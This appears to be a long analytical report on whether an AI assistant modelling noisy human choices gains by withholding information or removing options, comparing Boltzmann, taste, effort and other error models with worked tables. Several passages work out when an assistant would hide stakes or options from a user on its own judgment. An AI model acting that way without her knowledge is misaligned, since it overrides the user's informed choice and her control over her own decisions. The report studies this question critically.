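The flag example uses β = 1, but it also works for other positive values of β if the utilities are rescaled, because error rates depend only on the product of the two. If β is 0.1 and the better flag is worth 10 or 70 instead of 1 or 7, the user's error rates are the same as in the table above, and the utility gain from the summary is ten times as large.

Emmons and colleagues use this rescaling to prove that for every β above 0, there is an assistance game in which every optimal assistant interferes with observations, even though neither player has private information. The human in these games is Boltzmann-rational with that β and knows how the assistant behaves. The assistant's behavior counts as interference under both of their definitions, one for single actions and one for whole policies. Letting the assistant send the human messages would not help, since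 it has no private information to share.

The noise in the human's choices is the only possible cause of the interference. If the assistant has no private information and the human plays optimally, some optimal pair of policies provably involves no interfering actions. The proof relies on the human being able to ignore information, which a Boltzmann-rational human can't do.

For every β, there is a game that creates the incentive to withhold information, but which game does so depends on β. The result doesn't show that a single game creates the incentive at every β, or that most games create it at some β. The original flag game, with values of 1 and 7, stops favoring the summary once β is below about 0.77. So there is no level of reliability above or below which people are safe from this kind of filtering, but the result leaves open how often an assistant would meet a game that creates the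 incentive.

### Very noisy users

Emmons and colleagues prove that in any single decision, with any number of options and any signal, a user whose β is positive but small enough does at least as well with the signal as without it. They call this result counterintuitive. One might expect the noisiest people to need the most protection from detail.

The proof starts at β = 0, where she chooses at random and information makes no difference. As β rises from 0, her expected utility grows at a rate equal to the variance of the options' expected utilities, with every option weighted equally. With the summary, she expects the flags to be worth 4 and 0, a variance of 4. With the manual, she expects either 7 and 0, a variance of 12.25, or 1 and 0, a variance of 0.25, so the average variance is 6.25. At β = 0.01, she gets about 2.062 with the manual and 2.040 with the summary.

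The same comparison works for any signal. A signal can raise or lower her estimates, but their average must equal her prior estimates. Because variance is a convex function of the utilities, the average of the variances is at least as large as the variance of the averages, with equality only if the signal never changes the gap between any two options. Otherwise, information strictly helps over some range of small β, so withholding cannot be better at every β in any single-decision game.

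At β = 0.26, the user picks the better flag 74% of the time with the summary, whatever the stakes. With the manual, she picks it 86% of the time when 7 is at stake and 56% of the time when 1 is. She makes slightly more mistakes overall with the manual, but mostly when only 1 is at stake, and her expected utility is 0.339 higher. A more reliable user can't benefit in this way, because she already gets nearly all the high-stakes choices right.

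Feng and colleagues also find that noisier users should get more information, but they prove it for a platform trying to sell products, not for a benevolent assistant. If users were perfectly rational, the platform would add inferior products to its badge until a user who saw the badge was only just willing to buy. A noisy user at that point buys only half the time. To persuade her more often, the platform has to put fewer inferior products under the badge, which tells her more and leaves her at least as well off. The platform therefore discloses more to increase sales, whereas the assistant does so to help the user make better choices.

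### Very reliable users

At the other end of the scale, Emmons and colleagues consider a signal that never changes which option is best, so that it carries only information about stakes. Once β is large enough, the user does better without it, and strictly better unless the signal tells her nothing about the gaps. (Their printed proposition has the inequality the wrong way round. Both the proof and the text that introduces it show that withholding wins.)

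This is because a reliable user's error rate falls exponentially as the gap grows. A signal that changes the gap at all must sometimes make it smaller than the average she would otherwise have assumed. As β rises, her mistakes in those cases come to outweigh everything else. At β = 3, when the gap is 1, a user who reads the manual picks the worse flag 4.7% of the time, while a user who reads the summary picks it about six times in a million. The manual still prevents some mistakes in the high-stakes case, but the benefit is negligible because a user who reads the summary already makes hardly any.

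This doesn't apply to information about which option is best. Suppose flag 1 is better than flag 2 by 4 on average, but the manual would show either that it is better by 9 or that it is worse by 1, with equal probability. Relative to the value of flag 2, a user with β = 1 gets an average of 4.365 with the manual and 3.928 without it. A perfect chooser would get 4.5 with it and 4 without it. The manual helps both of them because it sometimes shows that flag 2 is better. As β grows, a user becomes more likely to choose the flag the manual shows is better, so the information keeps its value while the harm from learning the stakes disappears.

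Real documents usually contain both kinds of information, and an assistant may hide a detail because it wrongly judges that the detail affects only the stakes. The price of a hotel room, for example, affects only the stakes if the room is the best choice at any plausible price. If a high enough price would make another room better, hiding the price can leave even a very reliable user much worse off.

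*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) can look like further evidence that information hurts noisy choosers. It notes that bounded rationality might break Blackwell's guarantee, and it studies a lone Boltzmann-rational player with β = 5. The player sees a noisy signal about whether a risky action is worth 1 or −2, then chooses between that action and a safe one worth 0. Some changes to the signal raise her expected utility while lowering its mutual information, the number of bits it carries about the true state.

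But those changes make the signal more accurate in one state and less accurate in the other. Neither version can be produced by adding noise to the other, so Blackwell's comparison doesn't rank them, and even a perfect chooser can prefer the signal with fewer bits if it is more accurate in the state where accuracy matters more. When Bertschinger and colleagues reduce the signal's error rates, their player's expected utility goes up. That fits the pattern here, since the signal is about which action is better.

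### How large the incentive is

The next table gives the user's expected utility with each page as β varies. The last column shows how much more expected utility than the manual a different assistant could provide if it could read the manual itself and delete the worse flag. The differences use unrounded values.

| β | Manual | Summary | Gain from opening the summary instead | Gain from deleting the worse flag |
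|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 0 | 2.000 |
| 0.1 | 2.601 | 2.395 | −0.206 | 1.399 |
| 0.26 | 3.294 | 2.955 | −0.339 | 0.706 |
| 0.5 | 3.709 | 3.523 | −0.185 | 0.291 |
| 0.77 | 3.826 | 3.824 | −0.002 | 0.174 |
| 1 | 3.862 | 3.928 | 0.066 | 0.138 |
| 1.3 | 3.893 | 3.978 | 0.086 | 0.107 |
| 2 | 3.940 | 3.999 | 0.058 | 0.060 |
| 5 | 3.997 | 4.000 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The incentive to withhold appears just above β = 0.77 and peaks near β = 1.3 at about 0.086, which is about 2% of the user's expected utility. It then fades as β rises, because a user who almost never errs has little to gain from any kind of help. The manual's largest advantage, near β = 0.26, is four times as large as that peak.

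Other numbers could make the incentive only slightly larger. For any choice between two options in which the user knows which is better and the worse one is worth 0, hiding the stakes can raise her expected utility by at most about 5.6%, whatever her β. Her average loss from mistakes never exceeds 0.278/β, so the assistant can't recover more than that. It can recover most of that loss only if the average gap is large enough that she rarely errs when she assumes it, and her expected utility is then many times the amount recovered. Reaching the 5.6% limit requires an unusual situation in which the gap is moderate nearly all the time and enormous on rare occasions. The percentage would be smaller if the worse option had positive value, since the same gain would be a smaller share of the total.

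Deleting the worse flag helps the user most when her choices are noisiest. At β = 0 it doubles her expected utility, while the choice of page makes no difference because she ignores what she reads. Information can help or harm her only if she responds to it, but deletion works even if she doesn't. Emmons and colleagues call both "interference", which can make their results look inconsistent, because the assistant in their simulated shop has the most reason to interfere with the noisiest shoppers, while the assistant with the two pages has no reason to interfere with the noisiest users. The shop's assistant removes products, so its incentive follows the pattern in the last column.

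The two kinds of filtering help reliable users almost equally. At β = 2, opening the summary recovers about 98% of what the user would gain from having the worse flag deleted, and it leaves both flags available to her. An assistant helping such a user would have little reason to delete an option if it could withhold the stakes instead. At β = 1, the summary recovers slightly less than half, and at β = 0.5, only deletion helps.

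### The formula and the long manual

Emmons and colleagues give two informal explanations of the flag example. The first is that a long manual is easy to misread. The second is that more information can lead to "less clear-cut decisions", with a smaller difference between the right and wrong options. Only the second matches the formula, although most readers will probably picture the first.

The two explanations lead to different advice. If misreading were the problem, the assistant should prefer short pages, and it would have the most reason to simplify things for people who often get them wrong. In the model, length makes no difference. A one-line note with the exact values of both flags is as harmful as a long manual that contains them, and a forty-page proof that flag 1 is better would be as good as the summary if it left out how much better. Under the formula, a very noisy user should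 also have the full details.

The model's errors also differ in kind from those of someone who misreads a manual and types the wrong flag because she believes it is the right one. The user in the model knows for certain that flag 1 is better by 1, and still types flag 2 in 27% of cases. Her certainty makes no difference because her error rate depends only on the expected gap between the flags. She would err just as often if she thought that flag 1 had a 4/7 chance of being better by 7 and a 3/7 chance of being worse by 7, which is also an expected gap of 1. Many people would find the first decision easy and the second hard, and a model of error that reflected this could rank the two pages differently.

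The economics paper *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) models a situation closer to the story about the manual. A well-meaning principal decides what information to make available to a person who must make an effort to process it. The person can ignore any part of the information, and she makes the best choice given what she has taken in. The principal cares only about the quality of that choice, not the effort behind it, as a teacher might care about a student's exam result.

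The main example is an exam on which the right answer to each question is "true", "false" or "uncertain". If attention takes very little effort, the teacher has no need to hide anything. If it takes a moderate amount, the teacher gets better results by withholding some of the material. At the lower end of that moderate range, the teacher presents some of the true or false statements as uncertain. At the higher end, the teacher gives only the positive or only the negative side of some uncertain ones. With fewer distinctions to follow, the student attends more closely to those that remain and scores higher overall.

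Withholding never helps in their model if there are only two possible states of the world, because all the information is then about the same question and none of it can distract from the rest. The flag example has four states, since either flag may be better and the stakes may be high or low. A summary could therefore be better than the manual for an inattentive reader too, if the manual would distract her from the question of which flag to use. Whether the summary was better would depend on how much effort reading took her and on what she chose to skip, neither of which appears in the Boltzmann formula.

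## Whether the noise is a mistake or a preference

So far, this report has measured the user's welfare by the utility of what she chooses. This treats the noise in her choices as error, as Emmons and colleagues do. But the same formula describes McFadden's travellers, who choose perfectly for reasons the analyst can only partly see. If the user with the flags is like them, an assistant that hides things from her makes her worse off.

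### Identical choices from every menu

Suppose the user scores each option a as U(a) + ε(a) and picks the option with the highest score. The assistant can predict U(a) but not ε(a), which is drawn independently for each option from a Gumbel distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation about 1.28/β. In the mistake reading, ε(a) is an error of judgment, and the option is worth U(a) to her. In the taste reading, ε(a) is part of what she wants, and the option is worth U(a) + ε(a).

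For Gumbel draws, the probability that every score is below some number m is

exp( −c · e^(−βm) · Σ exp(β·U(b)) )

where c is a constant, about 0.56, that gives the draws a mean of 0. The probability density for option a having the highest score, with that score equal to m, is the same expression times βc·e^(−βm)·exp(β·U(a)). Only the last factor depends on a. So at any winning score, the options win in proportion to exp(β·U(a)), which is the Boltzmann formula. The winning score also follows a Gumbel distribution, and its mean is the log-sum value:

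L = (1/β) × log Σ exp(β·U(b))

The log-sum value is what a set of options is worth if the noise counts as part of the person's welfare.

The derivation is the same whether ε is an error or a taste, so both readings give the same choice probabilities from every menu, and no record of what the user picked can show which is right. *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness* (Ke, 2018) raises this as a basic difficulty for economists who want to study mistakes.

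The readings differ most over choices that look bad. On the menu with utilities 2, 1 and 0 at β = 1, a user who picks the last option gets 0 in the mistake reading. In the taste reading she gets 2.41 on average, the same as when she picks the first, because she picks the last option only when the unseen part of its utility is unusually large.

### Opposite advice from the same numbers

The table gives both measures of welfare for the two earlier examples, at β = 1:

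| What the user has | Welfare if the noise is a mistake | Welfare if the noise is a taste |
|---|---|---|
| Options worth 2, 1 and 0 | 1.575 | 2.408 |
| Options worth 2 and 1 | 1.731 | 2.313 |
| Options worth 2 and 0 | 1.762 | 2.127 |
| Only the option worth 2 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Two flags and the manual | 3.862 | 4.157 |
| Two flags and the summary | 3.928 | 4.018 |

If the noise reflects her preferences, removing option j lowers her welfare by (1/β) × log(1 / (1 − P(j))), where P(j) is the probability that she would have picked it. For a given β, the loss depends only on how often she would have picked the option. Removing the middle option lowers her welfare by 0.281 and removing the worst reduces it by 0.094, whereas the middle option was the better one to remove when the noise was treated as a mistake.

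In the taste reading, the manual is better for her than the summary because she can use it to judge when to follow her other reasons. Suppose she has a reason to prefer the "worse" flag that is worth 2 to her. If she learns from the manual that only 1 is at stake, she types that flag and is better off. With the summary, she assumes that 4 is at stake, so she types the other flag and gives up something she wanted more.

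The two readings disagree most about the noisiest users. With the same three options at β = 0.1, leaving only the best one gains 0.93 in the mistake reading and loses 10.02 in the taste reading. A low β means the user can't be relied on to choose well in the mistake reading, whereas in the taste reading it means the assistant knows very little about what she wants, because the unseen part of each option's value has a standard deviation of about 13 and the predicted values differ by at most 2.

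Economists who evaluate public policy usually treat the noise as taste. *Applied Welfare Economics with Discrete Choice Models* (Small and Rosen, 1981) shows how to measure welfare when people choose among separate options rather than how much to buy. For the Boltzmann formula, the benefit of a policy in money is the change in the log-sum value divided by the utility of an extra dollar, as long as the policy has little effect on how well off people are overall. A planner using this measure would count closing a bus line as a loss to its riders, even if the subway had a higher estimated utility for them. An assistant that used the same formula but treated the noise as error could count the closure as a gain.

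### Why filtering stops helping

If the noise is part of the user's preferences, an extra option can never make the user worse off. The user picks the option with the highest score, and adding an option can't lower the highest score. This holds for any distribution of ε. In the Gumbel case, the extra option also adds a positive term to the sum inside the logarithm.

The formula exaggerates the benefit of near-copies. If a booking site lists its only flight twice, the log-sum value rises by log(2)/β, or 0.69 at β = 1, because the formula gives each listing its own independent noise term ε. A real duplicate would have the same ε and add nothing, so removing it neither harms nor helps the user.

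More information can't hurt her, because the log-sum value is convex in the options' utilities. To see this, hold the ε's fixed. The highest of the scores U(a) + ε(a) is then a maximum of straight-line functions of the utilities, which is convex, and averaging over the possible ε's keeps it convex. A signal s leaves her expected utilities unchanged on average, and by Jensen's inequality the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average:

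E[ L(expected utilities given s) ] ≥ L(expected utilities without s)

The same argument applies to Blackwell's comparison. If adding noise to s produces a less informative signal t, her expected utilities after seeing t are averages of those she could have had after seeing s, so the inequality holds for each value of t.

With two options, the incentive to withhold in the mistake reading arises because the user's welfare is concave in the gap Δ once Δ is above about 2.4/β. In the taste reading, the second derivative of her welfare with respect to Δ is β·p(1 − p), where p is her chance of picking the better option. This is positive at every gap, so hiding the stakes never helps. In this reading the user chooses perfectly and the assistant sees only part of her preferences, so the classic theorem on the value of information applies to her.

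Treating the noise as taste doesn't remove the assistant's incentive to hide products based on private information. In Emmons and colleagues' simulated shop, an assistant that has seen two products' second attributes can raise the average second attribute of the visible products by 0.052 by hiding one product. At β = 1, a shopper whose noise reflects taste loses about 0.23 from having one product fewer, which outweighs that gain, so the assistant should hide nothing. At infinite β, there is no noise to interpret, and hiding one product still helps her slightly.

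### When noise saves effort

A third possibility is that people choose imprecisely because precision takes work. Suppose the user can set her own probability q(a) of picking each option, and chooses these probabilities to maximize

Σ q(a)·U(a) + (1/β) × H(q), where H(q) = −Σ q(a)·log q(a)

H is the entropy of her choice. It is 0 if she always picks the same option and highest if she picks at random, so the second term stands for the effort that she saves by not deliberating. With P(a) for the Boltzmann probabilities, the whole expression can be rewritten as

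L − (1/β) × Σ q(a)·log( q(a) / P(a) )

The sum is never negative, and it is 0 only if q equals P. She therefore does best by choosing with the Boltzmann probabilities, and her welfare, including the effort saved, is again the log-sum value.

For this user, opening the summary raises the average value of the flag she types by 0.066. But because she thinks that 4 is at stake every time, she also deliberates harder, which adds 0.205 in effort. An assistant that considered only results would still open the summary, much as the teacher in Lipnowski and colleagues' exam example withholds material to raise the student's score. A teacher who also counted the student's effort would have no reason to withhold material, because the student can skip whatever isn't worth the work.

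Whether removing options helps depends on how one measures effort. Measured by entropy, a user with β = 1 who picks at random among forty identical flights exerts log(40), or about 3.7, less effort than a user with only one flight, even though the second user has nothing to deliberate about. *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2015) handles this by subtracting κ × log(n) from the value of a menu with n options, where κ measures how much a person dislikes long menus. (The paper sets β to 1; otherwise the subtraction is κ/β × log(n).) The subtraction is the same for every option on the menu, so it doesn't change the person's choice probabilities.

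With κ = 0, their model gives the log-sum value. With κ = 1, picking at random takes no effort, and effort rises as her choice becomes more selective. The value is then the log-sum minus log(n), where n is the number of options, so the menu with utilities 2, 1 and 0 is worth 1.309. Removing the worst option raises this to 1.620, and leaving only the best raises it to 2.000. Removing an option helps whenever she would pick it less often than a random chooser would. Withholding information still never helps, because log(n) is the same whatever she reads and the log-sum is convex.

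Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, give a reason to take κ = 1 seriously. The person in their model doesn't know what the options are worth, and finding out lowers her utility in proportion to the expected fall in her uncertainty, or roughly to the number of yes-or-no questions she has to ask. If the options look alike to her beforehand, her optimal choice probabilities follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, and β is 1 divided by the utility she loses per unit of information. Her welfare is a log-sum whose option weights add up to 1, which for similar-looking options is the same as κ = 1. An assistant that removes bad options has done part of her research for her. This is probably close to what most people want from a shortlist, and the benefit doesn't depend on anyone making a slip.

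*Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2014) shows that formulas of this kind, which add a second term to expected utility, also describe someone who is unsure of her own utility and randomizes to hedge.

### Which choices are likely to be slips

The noise is more likely to be a mistake when the assistant's estimate of U includes most of what the user cares about. For a terminal command, it may include nearly everything. People run commands for their results, and someone who types the wrong flag rarely does so out of preference. Treating the noise as a mistake therefore fits Emmons and colleagues' example well.

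For films and meals, the estimate leaves out most of what matters. A person who orders fish three times out of four and curry the rest of the time isn't making a mistake when she orders curry. If an assistant fitted a β to her orders and then hid the curry, it would be treating one of her preferences as an error.

Mistakes are harder to tell from preferences when people choose insurance plans. People misjudge deductibles, and they may pick a plan that costs them more than an alternative would in almost any year. But a plan that looks expensive given someone's past claims may include a doctor she wants to keep, or cover a treatment she is expecting and hasn't mentioned. The noise probably includes both mistakes and preferences, often in the same decision.

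Taken literally, the mistake reading also has an awkward implication, even where slips are common. Ke shows that in models of this kind, improving an option can make a person worse off. If two options are worth 2 and 0 at β = 1, raising the 0 to 1 lowers her expected utility from 1.762 to 1.731, because she picks the second-best option more often. A benevolent assistant would then have a reason to leave a bad option bad, or even to make it worse. The log-sum value, by contrast, always rises when an option improves. Higher payoffs also never lower a person's expected utility in Matějka and McKay's model, so one can accept that people choose imperfectly without accepting this result.

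### Evidence beyond the choices themselves

Choices between menus are one source of evidence. Suppose the user can have a single option worth 1.8 or a menu of options with utilities 2, 1 and 0, from which she will choose later. At β = 1, the menu is worth 1.575 to her if she expects to make mistakes and 2.408 if she expects her tastes to vary. If she also applies the Boltzmann formula to this first decision, she takes the single option 56% of the time in the first case and 35% in the second. Ke uses two-stage choices like this one to distinguish mistakes from tastes.

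Fudenberg and Strzalecki give the example of a magazine subscription. Leaving price aside, someone whose noise reflects her tastes should lean against subscribing, because buying single issues lets her skip the ones she doesn't want. If she would skip 30% of the issues and still subscribes more than half the time, her κ must be above about 0.51. They admit that they would sometimes prefer one great option to a menu that adds several awful ones, partly because they know they make mistakes. But mistakes and the effort of choosing can both produce a dislike of long menus, so that dislike alone doesn't show which is the cause.

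These tests also assume that people can predict their own behavior. Ke's model requires the person to know how often she will err, and Ahn and Sarver's *Preference for flexibility and random choice* similarly characterizes the case in which someone correctly anticipates her later choices. An overconfident person would take the longer menu and then choose badly from it, because her choice of menu reflects what she believes about herself, which may be wrong.

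Another approach is to let people reconsider their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, paid people to report which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow. The participants then chose between lotteries, and the experimenters showed them where their choices broke rules they had endorsed. Many revised their choices to fit the rules, which suggests that they saw the original choices as mistakes. In a shorter online experiment, mistakes correlated with response times and measures of cognitive ability, which differences in taste alone wouldn't obviously produce.

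The direction in which people change their minds helps distinguish mistakes from preferences. A change of mind alone does not, because a person with varying tastes could also choose differently the second time. Suppose 1,000 people choose between two options with a utility gap of 1 at β = 1, and about 269 pick the option that the assistant thinks is worse. If everyone's tastes vary independently from one occasion to the next, about 197 people should switch in each direction on a second try. If reflection corrects mistakes, most of the switching should be towards the option the assistant thinks is better. If tastes differ between people but stay fixed, hardly anyone should switch.

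*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments that test whether people break such rules by mistake or on purpose, and notes that the two main approaches both involve some "education" or "preaching". Participants may revise a choice because the experimenter has hinted that they should. The experiments also use gambles, so they reveal little about flags or films.

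Regret is easier for an assistant to observe, but it is better evidence of a mistake when it comes before the person has seen the outcome. Someone who regrets a film after watching it may have chosen well and been unlucky, whereas a user who cancels a command a second after entering it, before seeing any result, has almost certainly made a slip.

Choosing a dominated option is the clearest case of a mistake. If one insurance plan costs more than another and never pays more, no belief about the buyer's future health can justify picking it. But the comparison has to include everything the buyer cares about. If switching to the cheaper plan takes an afternoon of paperwork, staying with the dominated one may be a reasonable way to save effort.

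### An assistant that can't tell

An assistant will often have to act without this evidence. Suppose it is deciding whether to remove the worse of two options, and gives probability q to the mistake reading and 1 − q to the taste reading. Removal gains gap × (1 − p) if the noise is a mistake and loses (1/β) × log(1/p) if it is a taste, where p is again the user's chance of picking the better option. For β = 1:

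| Gap | Chance that she picks the worse option | Gain if a mistake | Loss if a taste | Remove the worse option if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.048 | 0.644 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 0.189 | 0.474 | 72% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 0.269 | 0.313 | 54% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 0.238 | 0.127 | 35% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.072 | 0.018 | 20% |

When the options look almost equally good, the assistant needs to be nearly certain that the user's choices are errors before removing one, because it would gain little by being right and could take away something she often wants. When one option looks much worse, a fairly weak suspicion is enough, although removing that option matters less because she rarely picks it. For the two flags, opening the summary gains 0.066 if the noise is a mistake and loses 0.139 if it is a preference, so the assistant should open it only if q, the probability that the noise is a mistake,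 is above 68%.

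## Which results survive other models of human error

Even if the noise in a user's choices is a mistake, the Boltzmann formula is only one model of how people make mistakes. Emmons and colleagues leave other models to future work. Several exist, and their implications for removing options differ much less than their implications for withholding information.

Under all of these models of human error, an assistant that knows which option is best can't do better than leaving the human only that option. The models differ on what happens when the assistant removes just one option, and on whether it should hide the stakes.

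### Errors that ignore the stakes

In the simplest alternative, the user usually picks the best option but occasionally lapses and picks at random. If she lapses in 20% of her decisions, she types the wrong flag 10% of the time, whether the better flag is worth 1, 4 or 7. Her expected utility is ½ × 7 × 0.9 + ½ × 1 × 0.9 = 3.6 with the manual and 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 with the summary. The two are equal because her expected utility is linear in the gap, so she does equally well whether she knows the gap or only its average.

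Blackwell's guarantee also holds for this user. Information makes no difference during a lapse, and she chooses perfectly the rest of the time, so information is worth exactly 80% as much to her as to a perfect chooser. Switching on the log for the remote machine, which was worth 0.5 to the perfect chooser, is worth 0.4 to her. Manski and Sheshinski, who analyze this kind of error, point out that the same figures could describe a population in which 80% of people always choose well and 20% always choose at random.

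A second model keeps the Boltzmann formula but divides each gap by the range between the worst and best options in view. With two options, the gap equals the range, so the ratio is always 1 and the error rate is again constant. If β is 2 on this relative scale, the user picks the better flag 88% of the time and gets 3.523 with either page.

The result depends on which range of values the model uses. Economists have a version called contextual utility, which uses the range of possible outcomes rather than the range of the options' average values. It is one of five models that *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (2024) fits to people's choices between lotteries. A user with the summary knows that the outcome could be anything from 0 to 7, but the expected gap is only 4, so the ratio of gap to range falls to 4/7. She then gets 3.033 with the summary and still gets 3.523 with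 the manual, so withholding the stakes harms her.

The incentive can return if there is a third option, a disastrous flag worth −93 that the user knows about and that stays on the menu. The range is then between 94 and 100 whatever the manual reveals, so dividing by it barely changes the relative size of the gaps. For a user with a relative β of 100, the manual gives 3.869 and the summary 3.936, almost the same difference as under the ordinary formula.

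### Errors that shrink as the stakes grow

The incentive to withhold doesn't require the exact Boltzmann curve. Suppose the user's errors in judging the options follow a normal distribution, as in the model that economists call probit. Let σ be the standard deviation of the error in her comparison of two options. She picks the better one with probability Φ(Δ/σ), where Δ is the gap and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Her expected utility, measured from the worse option, and its second derivative are

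G(Δ) = Δ × Φ(Δ/σ)

G″(Δ) = (1/σ) × φ(Δ/σ) × [2 − (Δ/σ)²]

where φ is the normal density. The bracket changes sign when Δ/σ is the square root of 2, or about 1.4. Below that, knowing the stakes helps the user, and above it she does better without them. She picks correctly about 92% of the time at the turning point, as she does at the turning point of the Boltzmann formula.

With σ set to 1.81, which matches the spread of the Boltzmann noise at β = 1, the manual gives 3.854 and the summary 3.945. The gain from the summary is 0.091, compared with 0.066 under the Boltzmann formula.

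But errors that shrink with the gap aren't enough on their own to favor the summary. If the noise follows a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but produces extreme values far more often, the chance of picking the better option is ½ + arctan(Δ/s)/π, where s sets the width. This chance rises towards 1 as the gap grows, but Δ times this chance is convex at every gap, so no pair of gaps favors the summary. With s = 1, the manual gives 3.717 and the summary 3.688.

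The models differ in how quickly the error rate falls as the gap in value between the options grows. Under Boltzmann or normal noise, it eventually falls so fast that the user's average loss shrinks towards zero, so an assistant can reduce her losses by making her treat every decision as important. Under Cauchy noise, the error rate falls only in inverse proportion to the gap when the gap is large, so her average loss keeps rising towards a limit. An assistant that hides the stakes therefore needs to know how often people make very large errors of judgment, which are rare and hard to measure.

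### Errors that depend on the comparison

All of these models place each option on a single scale of value. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) contrasts these with models that add a separate measure of how hard two options are to compare. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) propose such a measure, which divides the gap in total value by the sum of the absolute differences on each feature, weighted by how much the person cares about that feature. The lower this ratio, the more often the person errs.

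If one option is at least as good as the other on every feature, the ratio is 1 and the error rate is at its minimum, no matter how small the gap is. The two flags have only one feature, their value, so the user errs equally often whether the gap is 1 or 7, and the assistant gains nothing by hiding the stakes.

Hiding trade-offs is different. In one of Shubatt and Yang's examples, an option scores 10, 7 and 9 on three equally important features and its rival scores 3, 15 and 5. The totals are 26 and 23, a gap of 3, but the feature differences add up to 19, so the ratio of the gap to that sum is only 0.16. An assistant that showed just the two totals would raise the ratio to 1. It would withhold the features but tell her the stakes exactly, whereas the summary does the reverse. To get the totals right, it would also have to know how she weighs the features.

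This model also makes it riskier to remove a single option. Suppose the menu has options worth 2, 1 and 0, and the user can't compare the best two at all but can see at once that the best beats the worst. Because she knows that the best option beats something and knows nothing about the middle one, she rates the best higher and picks it every time. If the assistant removes the worst option, she has to guess between the other two, and her expected utility falls from 2 to 1.5. If instead she can see only that the middle option beats the worst, she picks the middle one every time, and removing the worst raises her expected utility from 1 to 1.5.

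A decoy is an option that makes another look good. In Shubatt and Yang's model, a decoy works even if the person can't choose it, as long as they can see it. An assistant could therefore remove a bad option's influence by hiding it, but not by graying it out.

The table runs this menu through each model. The lapsing user lapses 20% of the time, and the relative β is 2.

| Model of error | All three options | Without the worst | Without the middle | Best only |
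|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 1.575 | 1.731 | 1.762 | 2.000 |
| Normal noise with the same spread | 1.574 | 1.709 | 1.730 | 2.000 |
| Random lapses | 1.800 | 1.900 | 1.800 | 2.000 |
| Boltzmann relative to the range | 1.575 | 1.881 | 1.762 | 2.000 |
| Only best and worst comparable | 2.000 | 1.500 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Only middle and worst comparable | 1.000 | 1.500 | 1.000 | 2.000 |

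The last column doesn't depend on the model, but the columns for removing a single option do. A lapsing user gains nothing when the assistant removes the middle option, because her random picks are worth 1 on average with or without it. When errors depend on the range, removing the worst option helps most, since it makes the difference between the other two look larger.

### Long documents and large proposals

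Emmons and colleagues' informal story, in which people misread long manuals, does not require noise in the choice itself. Suppose the user misreads the manual 10% of the time and the summary 2% of the time, and a misreading makes her think the wrong flag is better. On average she gets 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 with the manual and 4 × 0.98 = 3.92 with the summary. The gain is much larger than under the Boltzmann formula, and it grows with her error rate. If she misread both three times as often, she would get 2.8 with the manual and 3.76 with the summary.

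The summary can even contain some mistakes and still be more reliable than the manual. If it names the right flag with probability r, the user types the right one with probability 0.98r + 0.02(1 − r), where the second term covers cases where she misreads a wrong summary. This is higher than the manual's 90% as long as r is above about 92%. So a short page that leaves out rare exceptions can be better than a complete one, if the exceptions matter no more than the ordinary cases.

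If the human can read "flag 1 is better, by 7" as easily as "flag 1 is better", she does equally well with either message, so the assistant has no reason to hide the stakes in particular.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model a similar problem for assistants that suggest changes to code, text or designs. The user accepts a proposal with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−κ × [value gain − ρ × g(distance)]))

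Here κ plays the role of β, and distance measures how much the proposal would change. The function g converts distance into difficulty, and ρ sets how strongly difficulty lowers the chance of acceptance. A user may therefore reject a helpful but sweeping rewrite because it is hard to check.

The paper illustrates the formula with a value gain equal to the distance, g equal to the distance squared, κ = 1 and ρ = 0.5. If the assistant can make only one proposal, the user's expected gain is highest when the proposal is worth 2. She accepts it half the time, for an average gain of 1. A proposal worth 4 would be better for her, but she would accept it less than 2% of the time, for an average gain of 0.07. A benevolent assistant would therefore withhold the better proposal. This doesn't contradict the rule about leaving only the best option, because the user can always reject the proposal and keep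 what she has.

An assistant that plays safe in this model learns less about ρ. With the same numbers, the most informative proposal is worth about 3, and the user would reject it five times out of six. Zhu and colleagues prove more generally that the user will probably reject the most informative proposal. In their simulations, when difficulty of evaluation was the main obstacle, an assistant that planned for what it would learn from each answer did better than one that considered only the next step.

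### Errors that repeat

The Boltzmann formula treats each mistake as independent of earlier ones. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. A Boltzmann model in which her goal is to take the shortest route still predicts route B on the fifth day, because her earlier choices don't affect the prediction.

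Their alternative applies the formula to whole policies instead of separate actions. A person chooses a policy with probability proportional to exp(β × the policy's expected total reward) and then follows it. The assistant starts with this distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule as it watches her. After she has taken route A for four days, policies that favor route A are much more probable, so the assistant predicts route A again.

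Laidlaw and Dragan tested both models on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens tested, the Boltzmann model predicted players' actions no better than chance. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a model trained on recordings of other people, though it learned about each player from only one game of less than three minutes. AI partners trained with the policy distribution also worked better with a simulated human player than those trained with the Boltzmann model. Letting the partner remember the player's earlier actions made little difference, perhaps because such partners are harder to train.

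An assistant can help more precisely when users repeat their errors. Before it has seen the user choose from the menu worth 2, 1 and 0, the policy distribution can give the same probabilities as the Boltzmann formula at β = 1: 67% for the best option, 24% for the middle one and 9% for the worst. If she makes the same choice every time, the assistant can learn from one observation which kind of user she is. About two thirds of users need no filtering, and most of the rest need only the middle option filtered out. An assistant that assumed independent errors would keep filtering for everyone.

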